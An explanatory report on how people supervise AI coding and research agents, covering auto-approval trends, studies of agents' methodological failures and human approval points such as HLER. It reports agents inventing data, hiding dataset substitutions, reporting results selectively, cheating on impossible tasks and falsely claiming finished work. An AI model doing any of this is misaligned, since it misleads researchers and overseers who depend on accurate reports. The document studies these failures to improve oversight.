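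By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a permission prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Complacency or a change of strategy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

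Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy. New users approve each action, so they can stop a mistake when asked for approval and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A developer who knows which tasks the agent handles well may get more protection from watching a few risky moments than from clicking through 100 routine requests. Anthropic's internal figures also fit this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

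The same data are compatible with complacency. Users may have stopped reading the approval requests, found them annoying and turned them off. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises how little the interruption rate rose compared with the freedom that users gave the agent. Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, attributing 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Others came from users who had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% share applied at every level of experience, new users would supply context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. Turns may also last longer when nobody has to approve each action, which leaves more time to interrupt each one.

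The comparison also doesn't show that individual users changed. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. Part of the rise in auto-approval could also come from people discovering the setting, since manual approval was the default.

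Separating the two explanations would take data on errors as well as on approvals and interruptions.

| What to measure as users gain experience | If they become complacent | If they change strategy sensibly |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for serious planted errors | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Where users look | Less checking everywhere | Less checking of routine steps, but not of risky ones |
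| When users interrupt | Often unrelated to mistakes | Mostly soon after a mistake |
| Serious errors that surface later | A growing share of all serious errors | A steady or shrinking share |

Researchers would have to follow the same users over time and give them agents of similar reliability, or improvements in the agent would make the results hard to interpret. Anthropic's planted commands provide part of the first row and suggest complacency within a session. They don't show whether someone who has switched off the prompts and watches the agent's progress would do better or worse.

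In other software built on Anthropic's models, people supervise agents less closely on harder work. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This isn't necessarily careless, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may bring the harder tasks. But people are less involved where a mistake is probably harder to see, though some of Anthropic's customers may review the finished work in ways the company can't observe.

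### Whether agents' errors are harder to spot than people's

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that even attentive reviewers may find an agent's errors harder to spot than a human researcher's. Their paper is about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Their argument applies even if the agent deceives no one.

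Bowkis and colleagues consider tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system. Training an agent on human approval rewards work that looks right to the people judging it, so it removes only the errors they notice. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think training applies this pressure more strongly.

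Agents may make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. In the paper's example, an agent tests whether a model schemes against its developers and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not think to check. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely, and may in future rely on arguments that no reviewer can follow.

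The errors may also be related. Suppose ten papers support the same conclusion and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is about one in ten million. But if the papers share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is, that chance is at least 5%. Agents based on the same model could share such assumptions without anyone having written them down.

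The claim about training is plausible but easy to overinterpret. If a body of research contained 80 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time, training would remove 72 of the obvious errors and 2 of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
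| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 | 35% |

The catch rate has halved, as the argument predicts, but reviewers now miss only 17 errors, down from 26. More errors would get through only if training also created new subtle errors or the agents produced more research. Twice as much research of this quality would contain 34 missed errors. Bowkis and colleagues say only that agents' work could end up with more errors after review than equivalent human work. But reviewers who judged the agent by the number of errors they caught would see that number fall from 74 to 9 and conclude that the agent had become about eight times as reliable, when its total errors had fallen only from 100 to 26.

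Unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to catch, though this may depend mostly on whether the reviewer has heard of them. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs sometimes reported results that no code had produced, which a person would rarely do by accident. A reviewer who assumes that every reported number came from a calculation will miss this error, but one who knows that agents make it can find it by matching each number to a run.

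Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. In one test they cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and in another, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Evaluators could measure these rates because they had tasks with known answers and could recognise the cheating. Nobody can measure the rate of errors that reviewers don't recognise, so the known examples probably make agents' errors look easier to catch than they are.

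The studies of supervision don't settle the question either. Researchers wrote the errors in the Pakistani trial and the dangerous commands in the coding study, so neither measured how well people catch a model's own mistakes. The human experts in Miao and colleagues' welfare experiment reviewed agents' analyses but no human ones. A fair comparison would give reviewers human and agent work on the same questions, hide who produced it, and measure how many known errors they found in each.

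Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting the known answers from finished projects whose results came out after a model's training data ended, or from tasks that a specialist can judge reliably but a non-specialist can't. Until someone runs such a comparison, their argument is a good reason not to assume that reviewers will catch the same share of an agent's errors as of a human's.

It applies most strongly where people rarely discover mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences eventually correct their errors because later experiments fail, while a wrong judgement about an AI system's safety could do serious harm before anyone notices it. The political scientist's field falls between these two cases. Other researchers may contradict her result within a few years, but if they use similar agents on the same surveys, they may repeat the mistake.

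### From short tasks to the review of research

Reviewing research differs from these tasks in ways that could make people either better or worse at it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, although doctors in real consultations are still gathering information as they go. The physicians in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, and the researchers knew the answer to every case. A coding tester had to recognise one dangerous line.

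A scientist reviewing an agent's analysis may have days to do it, and her name will be on the paper, which should both help. But the flaw may not be in any single line. To catch a biased choice among a hundred models, she would have to notice a pattern across the whole run, with no correct answer to compare it with. The 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands is therefore not an estimate of the share of methodological failures she would find.

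Her institute could measure that by planting errors in its own traces. If reviewers found five of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 25%, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The planted errors would have to resemble real agent errors. They would also have to be rare, because reviewers who know that every second trace contains an error will read more carefully than usual.

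## Methodological failures found in AI research agents

An institute has to know which errors research agents make before it can plant realistic ones in its traces. The most controlled evidence comes from *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), which tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, two 2025 systems that can take machine-learning research from plan to finished paper.

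Their study came out in October 2026, but an earlier version, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, contains most of the experiments and gives the detailed counts. AI Scientist-v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. Their caution applies here, but some of the failures come from how the systems are built and could persist if a newer model were used in the same system.

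### A task that no model could have memorised

Language models train on much of the internet, so a system may do well on a standard dataset because the answers were in its model's training data. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes. A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth shape is red, it has an even number of squares, and the first triangle comes before the first circle. The system has to develop a method that predicts whether the rule accepts a row, test the method and write a paper.

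The researchers divided the data into three parts, as is usual in machine learning. A model learns from the training set, the researcher compares versions of the model on the validation set, and the test set is for one final measurement.

**Choice of benchmark.** A benchmark is a standard dataset for comparing methods. Luo and colleagues made 20 benchmarks, ranging from very easy to very hard, and gave them random five-letter names. They showed each system only the names and a "best published accuracy" for each benchmark, which they had set higher for the easier ones, and asked it to choose four.

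Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs. In 82% of those, it took the first four on the list, even though the researchers shuffled the list every time. AI Scientist-v2 chose about evenly from five levels of difficulty when it wasn't given the published scores. The share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47% when the scores were included.

It's hard to say why. The systems had little other information, and the instructions asked them to explain how the benchmarks suited their algorithm's strengths. They might also have taken a high score as a sign of an established benchmark. Whatever the reason, a method that does well on mostly easy problems may do badly on hard ones, and readers of the paper wouldn't know.

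**Data leakage** occurs when information from the test set reaches a model before the final test. To detect it, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, because no rule predicts random flips. A clearly higher score means the test labels reached the model or the system tested it on something else.

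Neither system showed clear signs of training on test data in its 20 runs. But AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97% in a fourth, because it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Luo and colleagues found such substitutions in seven of the 40 runs across both systems. Agent Laboratory disclosed neither of its two, and AI Scientist-v2 did not always disclose its own in its papers. The 2026 version adds a category for these substitutions, "dataset fabrication". They can mislead a reader as badly as training on test data would, since the reported accuracy belongs to a different dataset.

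**Choice of metric.** Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would report only the better of two equally sensible accuracy scores. They defined one score to give more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours, then corrupted the test labels so that one score came out lower.

Agent Laboratory's choice of which scores to report mostly followed the order in its instructions. When the shape score was listed first, the system reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the worse score. When the colour score was listed first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape score, which was better each time, but three runs are too few to show a preference for the better score. In 16 of 40 runs, AI Scientist-v2 used other measures instead of either score, such as training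 loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence of deliberate cherry-picking in either system.

**Selection after the fact** means reporting the best of several runs after looking at their test results. Each system has an evaluator, a language model that decides which run to carry forward. The researchers took five runs from each of 20 projects, chosen so that training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order, and asked the evaluator to choose one. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best run had the worst test score, and asked again.

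| Run the evaluator chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

An evaluator that ignored test scores would have chosen about the same way both times. Neither system trained its models on test data, but both gave their evaluators the test scores, and the evaluators favoured runs that scored well. Developers could prevent this by withholding the test scores until the evaluator has chosen.

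Reversed scores are artificial, though. In a real project, runs that do well in validation usually do well on the test set too, so the evaluator would often pick the same run whether it used validation or test scores. Selection is most harmful when several runs are about equally good and luck decides which scores highest.

### How much the best of twenty exaggerates

Suppose a system builds 20 variants of a method. Each would be right 70% of the time in the long run, and the system tests each on 1,000 examples. Chance alone makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of

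σ = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

expected best score ≈ 70 + 1.87 × 1.45 ≈ 72.7%

| Variants tried | Expected best score, 1,000 test examples | Expected best score, 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 71.1% |

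If the published record were 72%, one variant chosen in advance would have about an 8% chance of beating it, while the best of 20 would have about an 80% chance. If it did, the paper would report a new record for a method that is really two points worse than the old one.

Real variants often make the same mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration. A system can avoid it by choosing a variant on the validation set and evaluating that variant once on the test set. The expected test score is then 70%, however many variants the system tried.

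The table also shows a limit of the leakage experiment. With its 10,000 test examples, picking the best of 20 would add less than a percentage point, so a score near the 70% ceiling doesn't rule out selection.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) describes a case from another evaluation, InnovationEval. Agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

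Current models also report results selectively. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time, but the agents reported one in 54% to 98% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 54%, and GPT-6.1-Sol had a rate of 88%.

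Asking an agent for a compelling finding encourages selective reporting, so these rates don't apply to an agent testing one fixed hypothesis. Behaviour also varied between models. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

Researchers can measure this tendency because, unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on random subsamples of the data and estimate

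λ = (how often it picks the analysis when the p-value is favourable) / (how often it picks the analysis overall)

By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is roughly λ times the original. If λ is 2, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The method requires many extra runs and assumes that the agent's selection behaviour is stable.

### When every analysis passes review

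Selection is harder to recognise when researchers disagree about the right way to analyse the data. In their welfare experiment, Miao and colleagues got diverging conclusions from analyses that mostly passed review. They found the same pattern when they tested whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether gut bacteria affect body weight. For each question, they ran 20 agents with each of two opposing beliefs.

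Part of the gap came from what the agents explored and part from which result they reported. In the immigration study, the choice of measure mattered most. Analyses that counted all immigrants in a country tended to show negative effects on support for welfare, while those that counted new arrivals tended to show positive ones. The odds of using new arrivals were 2.2 times as high for agents with the pro-immigration belief. Both measures are defensible, so a reviewer has no reason to call either an error.

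Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 immigration analyses that had passed an AI review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. Suppose the political scientist's agent reports one of the positive ones. Her reviewer finds a sensible measure, a suitable model and working code. All of this would look the same whether the agent chose the model in advance or because it gave a positive estimate, so even a very careful reviewer couldn't tell which had happened. A second reviewer wouldn't help, because the evidence is in the analyses the agent left out.

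Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the other results that an analyst could have obtained from the same data. Their "m-value" is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low) and (share with a result at least as high)

If only 3% of the analyses gave an estimate as high as the political scientist's, m would be 0.06. Generating the comparison set for the immigration question cost about $100.

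A low m-value is a reason to ask how the agent chose the analysis. It doesn't show that the analysis is wrong, because the best approach may be one that few agents try. The value also depends on the models and instructions that produced the comparison set.

### Tasks with no honest way to finish

Some failures begin when an agent can't do what it was asked to do. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models 33 tasks in which the only correct response was to admit that the work couldn't be completed as requested. In one, a file that should have held sensor readings contained only column names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from it, gave temperatures and vibration levels, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in the file.

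Yang and colleagues classed 15.6% of 231 runs as misconduct and another 18.6% as methodologically flawed, a combined 34.2%. They labelled the runs themselves and didn't measure how well they agreed with one another.

The combined rate doesn't describe ordinary use, because every task in the benchmark contained a trap. If one real task in 50 contained such a trap and agents mishandled a third of those, the traps would spoil fewer than 1% of tasks. The combined rate also depends heavily on which traps the benchmark includes. Four of the 11 categories (choice of benchmark, use of test data, choice of metric and quietly simplifying the task) produced problems in 2 of 84 runs (2%), while the other seven produced them in 77 of 147 (52%).

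Some of these tasks closely resemble Luo and colleagues' experiments, and the models did much better on them. Yang and colleagues used newer models and a simpler agent with no separate evaluator, so either change could explain the improvement.

Instructions affected how honest the agents were. The standard prompt told them not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and under it they concealed invented data in 13 of 63 runs on tasks with missing data. Without the pressure to finish, they concealed it in 2 of 63 runs but invented data about as often. Letting an agent give up may therefore make its reports more honest without stopping it from inventing data. Yang and colleagues write that every model invented data in all of the tasks with missing data, but their own counts are lower.

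An unsupported number in an agent-written paper can be a real result attributed to the wrong source. On a benchmark of open research problems, an AI judge passed only 21 of 135 agent-written papers for integrity. That pass rate is uncertain, because a second AI judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the 135 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Simply searching the files for each number would miss 87% to 95% of these misattributions.

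### How human researchers compare

People make these mistakes too, but few studies have given people and agents the same work. The immigration study comes closest, because 42 human teams with a declared view on the subject had already analysed the same survey.

| Average gap between the pro- and anti-immigration groups | Human teams | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in welfare support per percentage point of immigrants | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
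| Z statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) | 0.6 | 5.7 |

The agents disagreed somewhat less than the human teams about the size of the effect, but their opposing results looked far more statistically certain, so a reader who relied on significance would find their disagreement much more striking. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers assigned the agents' beliefs, while the human teams already held theirs.

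The human results also show signs of selection. Of 897 analyses the teams reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range. Different methods may explain part of this excess, because about a fifth of the human analyses used model types the agents never tried.

No human group took Luo and colleagues' tests or SciIntegrity-Bench, so neither can show whether agents are worse than people. For reported numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of psychology papers that found at least one statistical inconsistency in about half of them. That check looked for numbers that contradict each other within a paper. Avoiding such contradictions is a much easier standard to meet than making sure each number can be traced to the right experiment.

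### Where failures arise and whether the paper shows them

An AI auditor that read only the finished papers did barely better than chance at finding the failures Luo and colleagues studied. A paper can also omit information that the agent recorded. In an example from *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a coding agent's report left out a warning that the agent had used the validation set both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three AI auditors failed to notice.

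| Stage | Failure | Visible in the final paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing easy benchmarks, or the first ones listed | Partly; the paper names the benchmarks used but may not mention the others |
| Planning | Replacing the metric that the user asked for | Yes, to a reader who has the instructions |
| Preparing data | Using a subset or generated data | Only if the agent discloses it |
| Preparing data | Inventing data to fill a gap | Only if the agent discloses it |
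| Analysis | Exploring the choices that favour a belief | No |
| Selection | Reporting the run with the best test score | Rarely; a much lower validation score would be a clue |
| Interpretation | Treating a correlation as a cause | Often, to a reader who knows the subject |
| Writing up | Attaching a real number to the wrong experiment | Rarely; the number usually looks plausible |
| Writing up | Leaving out a warning | No |

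The failures not visible in a paper occur at stages from data preparation to the write-up, so a reviewer can't find them all by checking one stage. The trace of a run can expose most of them, but some selection happens between runs. If the political scientist runs her agent five times with slightly different instructions and submits the result she likes best, even a complete trace of that run may show nothing of the other four. The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that she settled on the instructions before seeing any results.

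## Human approval points inside the research process

HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) requires a person to approve an agent's main choices before the results are known. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared it with a version that ran without human approval, a comparison few other studies of research agents have made.

### How HLER divides the work

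HLER takes a dataset and a broad topic and writes an economics paper in 20 to 25 minutes, for about a dollar. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes questions, criticises the research design, drafts the paper and reviews it. Fixed code builds the dataset and calculates the estimates, so the model can't quietly change the sample or invent a result at that stage. A person has to approve three things:

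- **The question**, chosen from several that the model proposes before anyone has estimated anything.
- **The identification strategy**, which is the plan for separating cause from correlation. The person approves it before seeing the final estimates.
- **Publication** of the finished paper.

With HLER, the political scientist would choose a claim about immigration, approve a plan such as comparing each country with itself over time, and only then see the estimate, so she couldn't reject the plan for giving an answer she disliked. Zhu and colleagues compare this to preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing its results, except that HLER's software enforces the order.

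The software enforces it only within one run. The political scientist could still try ten questions, for at most $15 or so, and report only the one that gave a significant result. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, describe an earlier version with approval points only for the question and publication, and warn that this version doesn't solve the problem. HLER does record the questions the person passed over, which would help a reviewer who asked for the record.

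In one run, HLER proposed to estimate whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had reduced inflammation by comparing eligible rural residents with ineligible urban residents. This design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. A fixed statistical check showed that their trends had diverged before the scheme began, by about four standard errors. Early drafts played this down and presented a restricted sample as a possible fix. After several rounds of AI review, the problem became a reason not to publish, and the person refused publication.

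The refusal kept a false causal claim from circulating. But the check had already exposed the flaw at the stage where a person approves the strategy. That approval point is meant to stop this kind of flaw, yet the study still went on to drafting.

### The main comparison

Zhu and colleagues did 280 runs. The main comparison used 200 of them, with 25 runs of each version on each of four datasets. The unconstrained version used the same model and the same prompts for reasoning tasks, but the model also wrote the code for the data and estimates and moved from stage to stage without approval.

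Three economists or quantitative social scientists judged every run, and the majority view counted. They checked whether the data could answer the question, the identification was credible, and the text matched the estimates and cited real sources. They found critical failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the HLER runs.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | HLER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
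| UK Biobank, health data on about 500,000 people | 64% | 12% | 52 points |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 72% | 16% | 56 points |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 64% | 20% | 44 points |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning | 88% | 16% | 72 points |

HLER did better on all four. The difference was largest for the Qing registers, which were probably the data least familiar to the model, but 25 runs per version are too few to rule out chance.

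The experts also assigned each failed run a main cause. Invented references and other fabrications fell from 21 runs to 3, mismatches between results and text from 18 to 3, and questions that couldn't be answered with the data from 17 to 4. Faulty identification fell the least, from 15 to 5.

### Fixed code or human approval

HLER differs from the unconstrained version in both its fixed code and its human approval, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. Zhu and colleagues used the other 80 runs for an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They ran each combination 20 times, dividing the runs between the two Chinese surveys.

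| Share of runs with a critical failure | A person approves | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| The model writes the code | 45% | 70% |

On average, human approval lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points and fixed code lowered it by 30. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 0 to 40 points for approval and about 10 to 50 for fixed code. An institute that could adopt only one would have slightly better grounds for choosing fixed code, which also takes no reviewer time.

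The results suggest that human approval and fixed code partly cover for each other. Approval prevented more failures when the model wrote the code (25 points) than when the code was fixed (15 points). Removing both safeguards therefore raised failures by 50 points, more than the 40 points from adding up the separate removals. Zhu and colleagues interpret this gap the opposite way, suggesting that the safeguards may be complements, meaning that each works better alongside the other. With 20 runs per combination, the data can't settle the matter, and they call their interpretation exploratory.

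It's also unclear how fixed code helped. In the main comparison, the experts blamed only one failure in each version mainly on data processing or faulty execution, even though the model had written all the code in the unconstrained runs. Each failed run was assigned only one main cause, so bad code may have been recorded under another label, such as a mismatch between the results and the text.

Because the ablation turned all three approval points on or off together, it can't show whether a person who approved only publication would have prevented nearly as many failures while making a third as many decisions.

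### What counts as a failure

Zhu and colleagues counted a run as successful containment when the person refused to publish a flawed paper. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers from readers. But the unconstrained version had no way to withhold a paper, so some of the difference between 72% and 16% comes from refusals rather than better research.

| Share of runs | Unconstrained | HLER |
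|---|---|---|
| Question that the data can answer | 37% | 83% |
| Credible identification | 31% | 65% |
| Text consistent with results and sources | 29% | 78% |
| Any critical failure | 72% | 16% |

The identification was not credible in 35 of the 100 HLER runs, but only 16 runs counted as failures, so at least 19 of the 35 were not counted. The person probably refused to publish many of these. Others may have passed because the causal claim was removed from the paper. In a study of urban health insurance, for instance, people tended to join the scheme when they retired, and poor health can lead to retirement. The final draft reported an association instead of the earlier claim that insurance increased spending on care.

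The paper doesn't report how many publications the approvers refused. If they refused all 19, HLER released at most 81 papers, and the 16 failures made up about 20% of those. If every run had to meet all three criteria and refusals earned no credit, about 72% of unconstrained runs and at least 35% of HLER runs would fail. HLER would then have cut the rate of flawed research by about half at best, not by more than three quarters as the published figures suggest.

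Counting refusals as successes also rewards approvers who are too strict, since one who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. To judge approvers, an institute would also need to know how many sound papers they turned down.

Zhu and colleagues didn't observe how long the approvers spent on each decision, what they looked at, or whether other people would have decided differently, so the experiment doesn't show what share of problems approvers catch. The 100 HLER runs in the main comparison involved around 300 approvals, and nobody knows whether the last 50 got as much attention as the first 50. In ordinary use, a researcher who wants a publication may be less willing to withhold approval.

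Other differences between the versions could have affected the result. Unlike the unconstrained version, HLER also has AI agents that work at the approval points. The experts weren't told which version they were judging, but a record that ended with a human refusal would have revealed it.

The improvement in feasible questions may not be due to people at all. In Zhu and Wang's earlier test, before a person chose among the model's proposed questions, 87% were feasible when the model received a description of the variables and gaps in the data, and 41% were feasible when it received only the dataset's name and a topic. These rates are close to the 83% and 37% in the later experiment. Zhu and colleagues describe the two versions as having the same division into agents, so a missing data description may not explain the later difference. But the earlier test shows that better information alone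 can produce an improvement of this size.

### How much effort to spend on approval

Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for dividing a researcher's time. For each task that an agent does, the researcher has one unit of effort. She spends a share λ at an approval point for that task and the rest on general oversight of the project. The best share is

λ* = (1/ψA) log(χ n ψA / ψZ)

where log is the natural logarithm and

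- **n** is the number of candidate outputs that the model generates for the task.
- **χ** describes how similar the candidates are in quality. A higher value means less variation.
- **ψA** is how productive effort is at the approval point.
- **ψZ** is how productive effort is in general oversight.

The formula comes from a model of research quality, Q:

log Q = constant + ψZ(1 − λ) − χ n e^(−ψA λ)

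The term with ψZ is the benefit of general oversight, which shrinks as λ rises. The last term is a "coordination burden", the difficulty of dealing with many candidates, which shrinks as the researcher puts more effort into the approval point. The best λ is where moving a little more effort to the approval point reduces the burden by exactly as much as it costs in lost oversight:

χ n ψA e^(−ψA λ) = ψZ

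Solving this for λ gives the formula. Take χ = 2, ψA = 3 and ψZ = 4:

| Candidates (n) | χ n ψA / ψZ | Best share at the approval point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 150 | 1.67, so all of it |

With five candidates, the researcher should spend about two thirds of her effort on approval. With the political scientist's hundred models, the formula gives a share above 100%, so she should spend all her effort on approving that choice. This fits the evidence on selection from many results.

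The best share is zero when

χ n ψA ≤ ψZ

because even the first minute at the approval point would then be worth no more than a minute of general oversight. With one candidate, χ = 2 and ψA = 3, this happens once ψZ reaches 6. The model therefore allows full automation of a task that produces few candidates, if general oversight works well enough.

The formula leaves out the model's familiarity with the task. Zhu and colleagues assume that familiarity multiplies quality by the same factor however the researcher divides her effort, so it doesn't affect which division is best. They still expect approval points to prevent more failures on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a paper needs a quality of 10 to be acceptable and approval raises quality by half. Approval might raise the paper from a familiar task from 20 to 30, though it was already acceptable, and the paper from an unfamiliar task from 8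 to 12, which makes it acceptable. A researcher with both tasks might sensibly take time from the familiar one, but the formula can't produce that result because it gives every task the same unit of effort.

The formula is better for thinking about the trade-off than for setting a timetable. Nobody has measured its four inputs for a real project, and the experiment didn't vary them. In the example with five candidates, modeled quality at the best division is about 400 times what it would be with no approval effort, a ratio with no obvious meaning for a research paper.

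The role of χ is also questionable, because the formula puts more effort into approval when candidates are more alike, whereas careful choice would seem to matter more when they differ. This result follows from the assumption, untested in the experiment, that the coordination burden grows with χ.

### Approval points in other systems

Other systems have people intervene at different stages, often after results are available. Carl, from the Autoscience Institute, and Zochi, from Intology, both write computer science papers. According to Luo and colleagues, human experts must check the output of each system after it develops an idea, again after the experiments, and again after it writes the paper.

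It is less clear what people do at these points. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) describes reviewers who give "continue" or "stop" signals at certain stages to save computing time, without shaping the research. Such a reviewer might stop a sound project because it looked unpromising, or let a flawed one continue because its results looked good. Conference reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers, but Undark (2026) reports that the amount of human input varied between papers, so the acceptances provide little evidence about the value of the checkpoints.

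Zochi's checkpoints seem to have changed over time. Intology says in *Zochi publishes a paper* that a later version worked without people except during manuscript preparation, when they mostly made figures and fixed formatting. Staff still verified all the results and code before submission. Most of the human work now comes at the end, when people can stop a bad paper but it is too late to avoid the wasted effort.

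Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* explains that, for the papers submitted to human reviewers, team members picked the most promising work at each major stage. If "promising" means a high test score, this adds the same selection bias as the AI evaluators did in Luo and colleagues' experiments. HLER avoids some of this bias by getting human approval for the question and strategy before the final estimates exist.

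DiscoveryAgent, a system from Stanford and other institutions, is designed to show scientists the results before they decide what to test next. It works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. Between rounds, the system proposes new hypotheses, and the scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write their own. The agent then works alone, with a limit of 10 or 25 assignments per round in most of the projects. In an economics project, it completed 160 assignments over seven rounds, so the economist redirected it about once every 25 assignments.

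One test compared this "hypothesis steering" with an autonomous run at predicting how mutations affect proteins, using data from 217 sets of experiments. The score was the median rank correlation between predictions and measurements, where 1 would be perfect.

| | Steered by a scientist | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation | 0.551 | 0.531 |
| Sets of experiments where it did better | 134 of 217 | 83 of 217 at most |

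The improvement is statistically significant, but it may not be due to steering. The steered run used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write and run code in its first eight rounds, while the autonomous run used Sonnet 4.6. A simpler coding agent on the same task scored 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet, a larger gap than the one between the steered and autonomous runs. *DiscoveryAgent* acknowledges that the improvement can't be attributed to steering alone because the models and budgets differed. The comparison also included only one run of each kind, and a different scientist might have helped more or less.

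The scientists' accounts suggest which problems people can and can't catch by choosing hypotheses. An astronomer found that working in rounds reduced approval fatigue and left time to consult colleagues. The economist repeatedly had to stop the agent from turning descriptive findings into causal claims, a problem that is visible in a report. In a genetics project, however, the agent treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, which undermined that round's conclusion. An audit later exposed the mistake in this project, where the biologist went on to choose hypotheses for nine more rounds.

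Seeing the results between rounds was fairly safe in the protein task because the researchers kept the final test data away from the agent. A scientist who followed a misleading pattern would have got a worse score on that data. The political scientist has no such test. If she steers her agent towards estimates that fit her views, her approvals add her bias to the agent's. She could set aside some of the countries before the first round and use them only once, at the end, to test her chosen model. Otherwise, she would do better to approve the model before seeing any estimates, as HLER requires.

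## What the reviewer is given to examine

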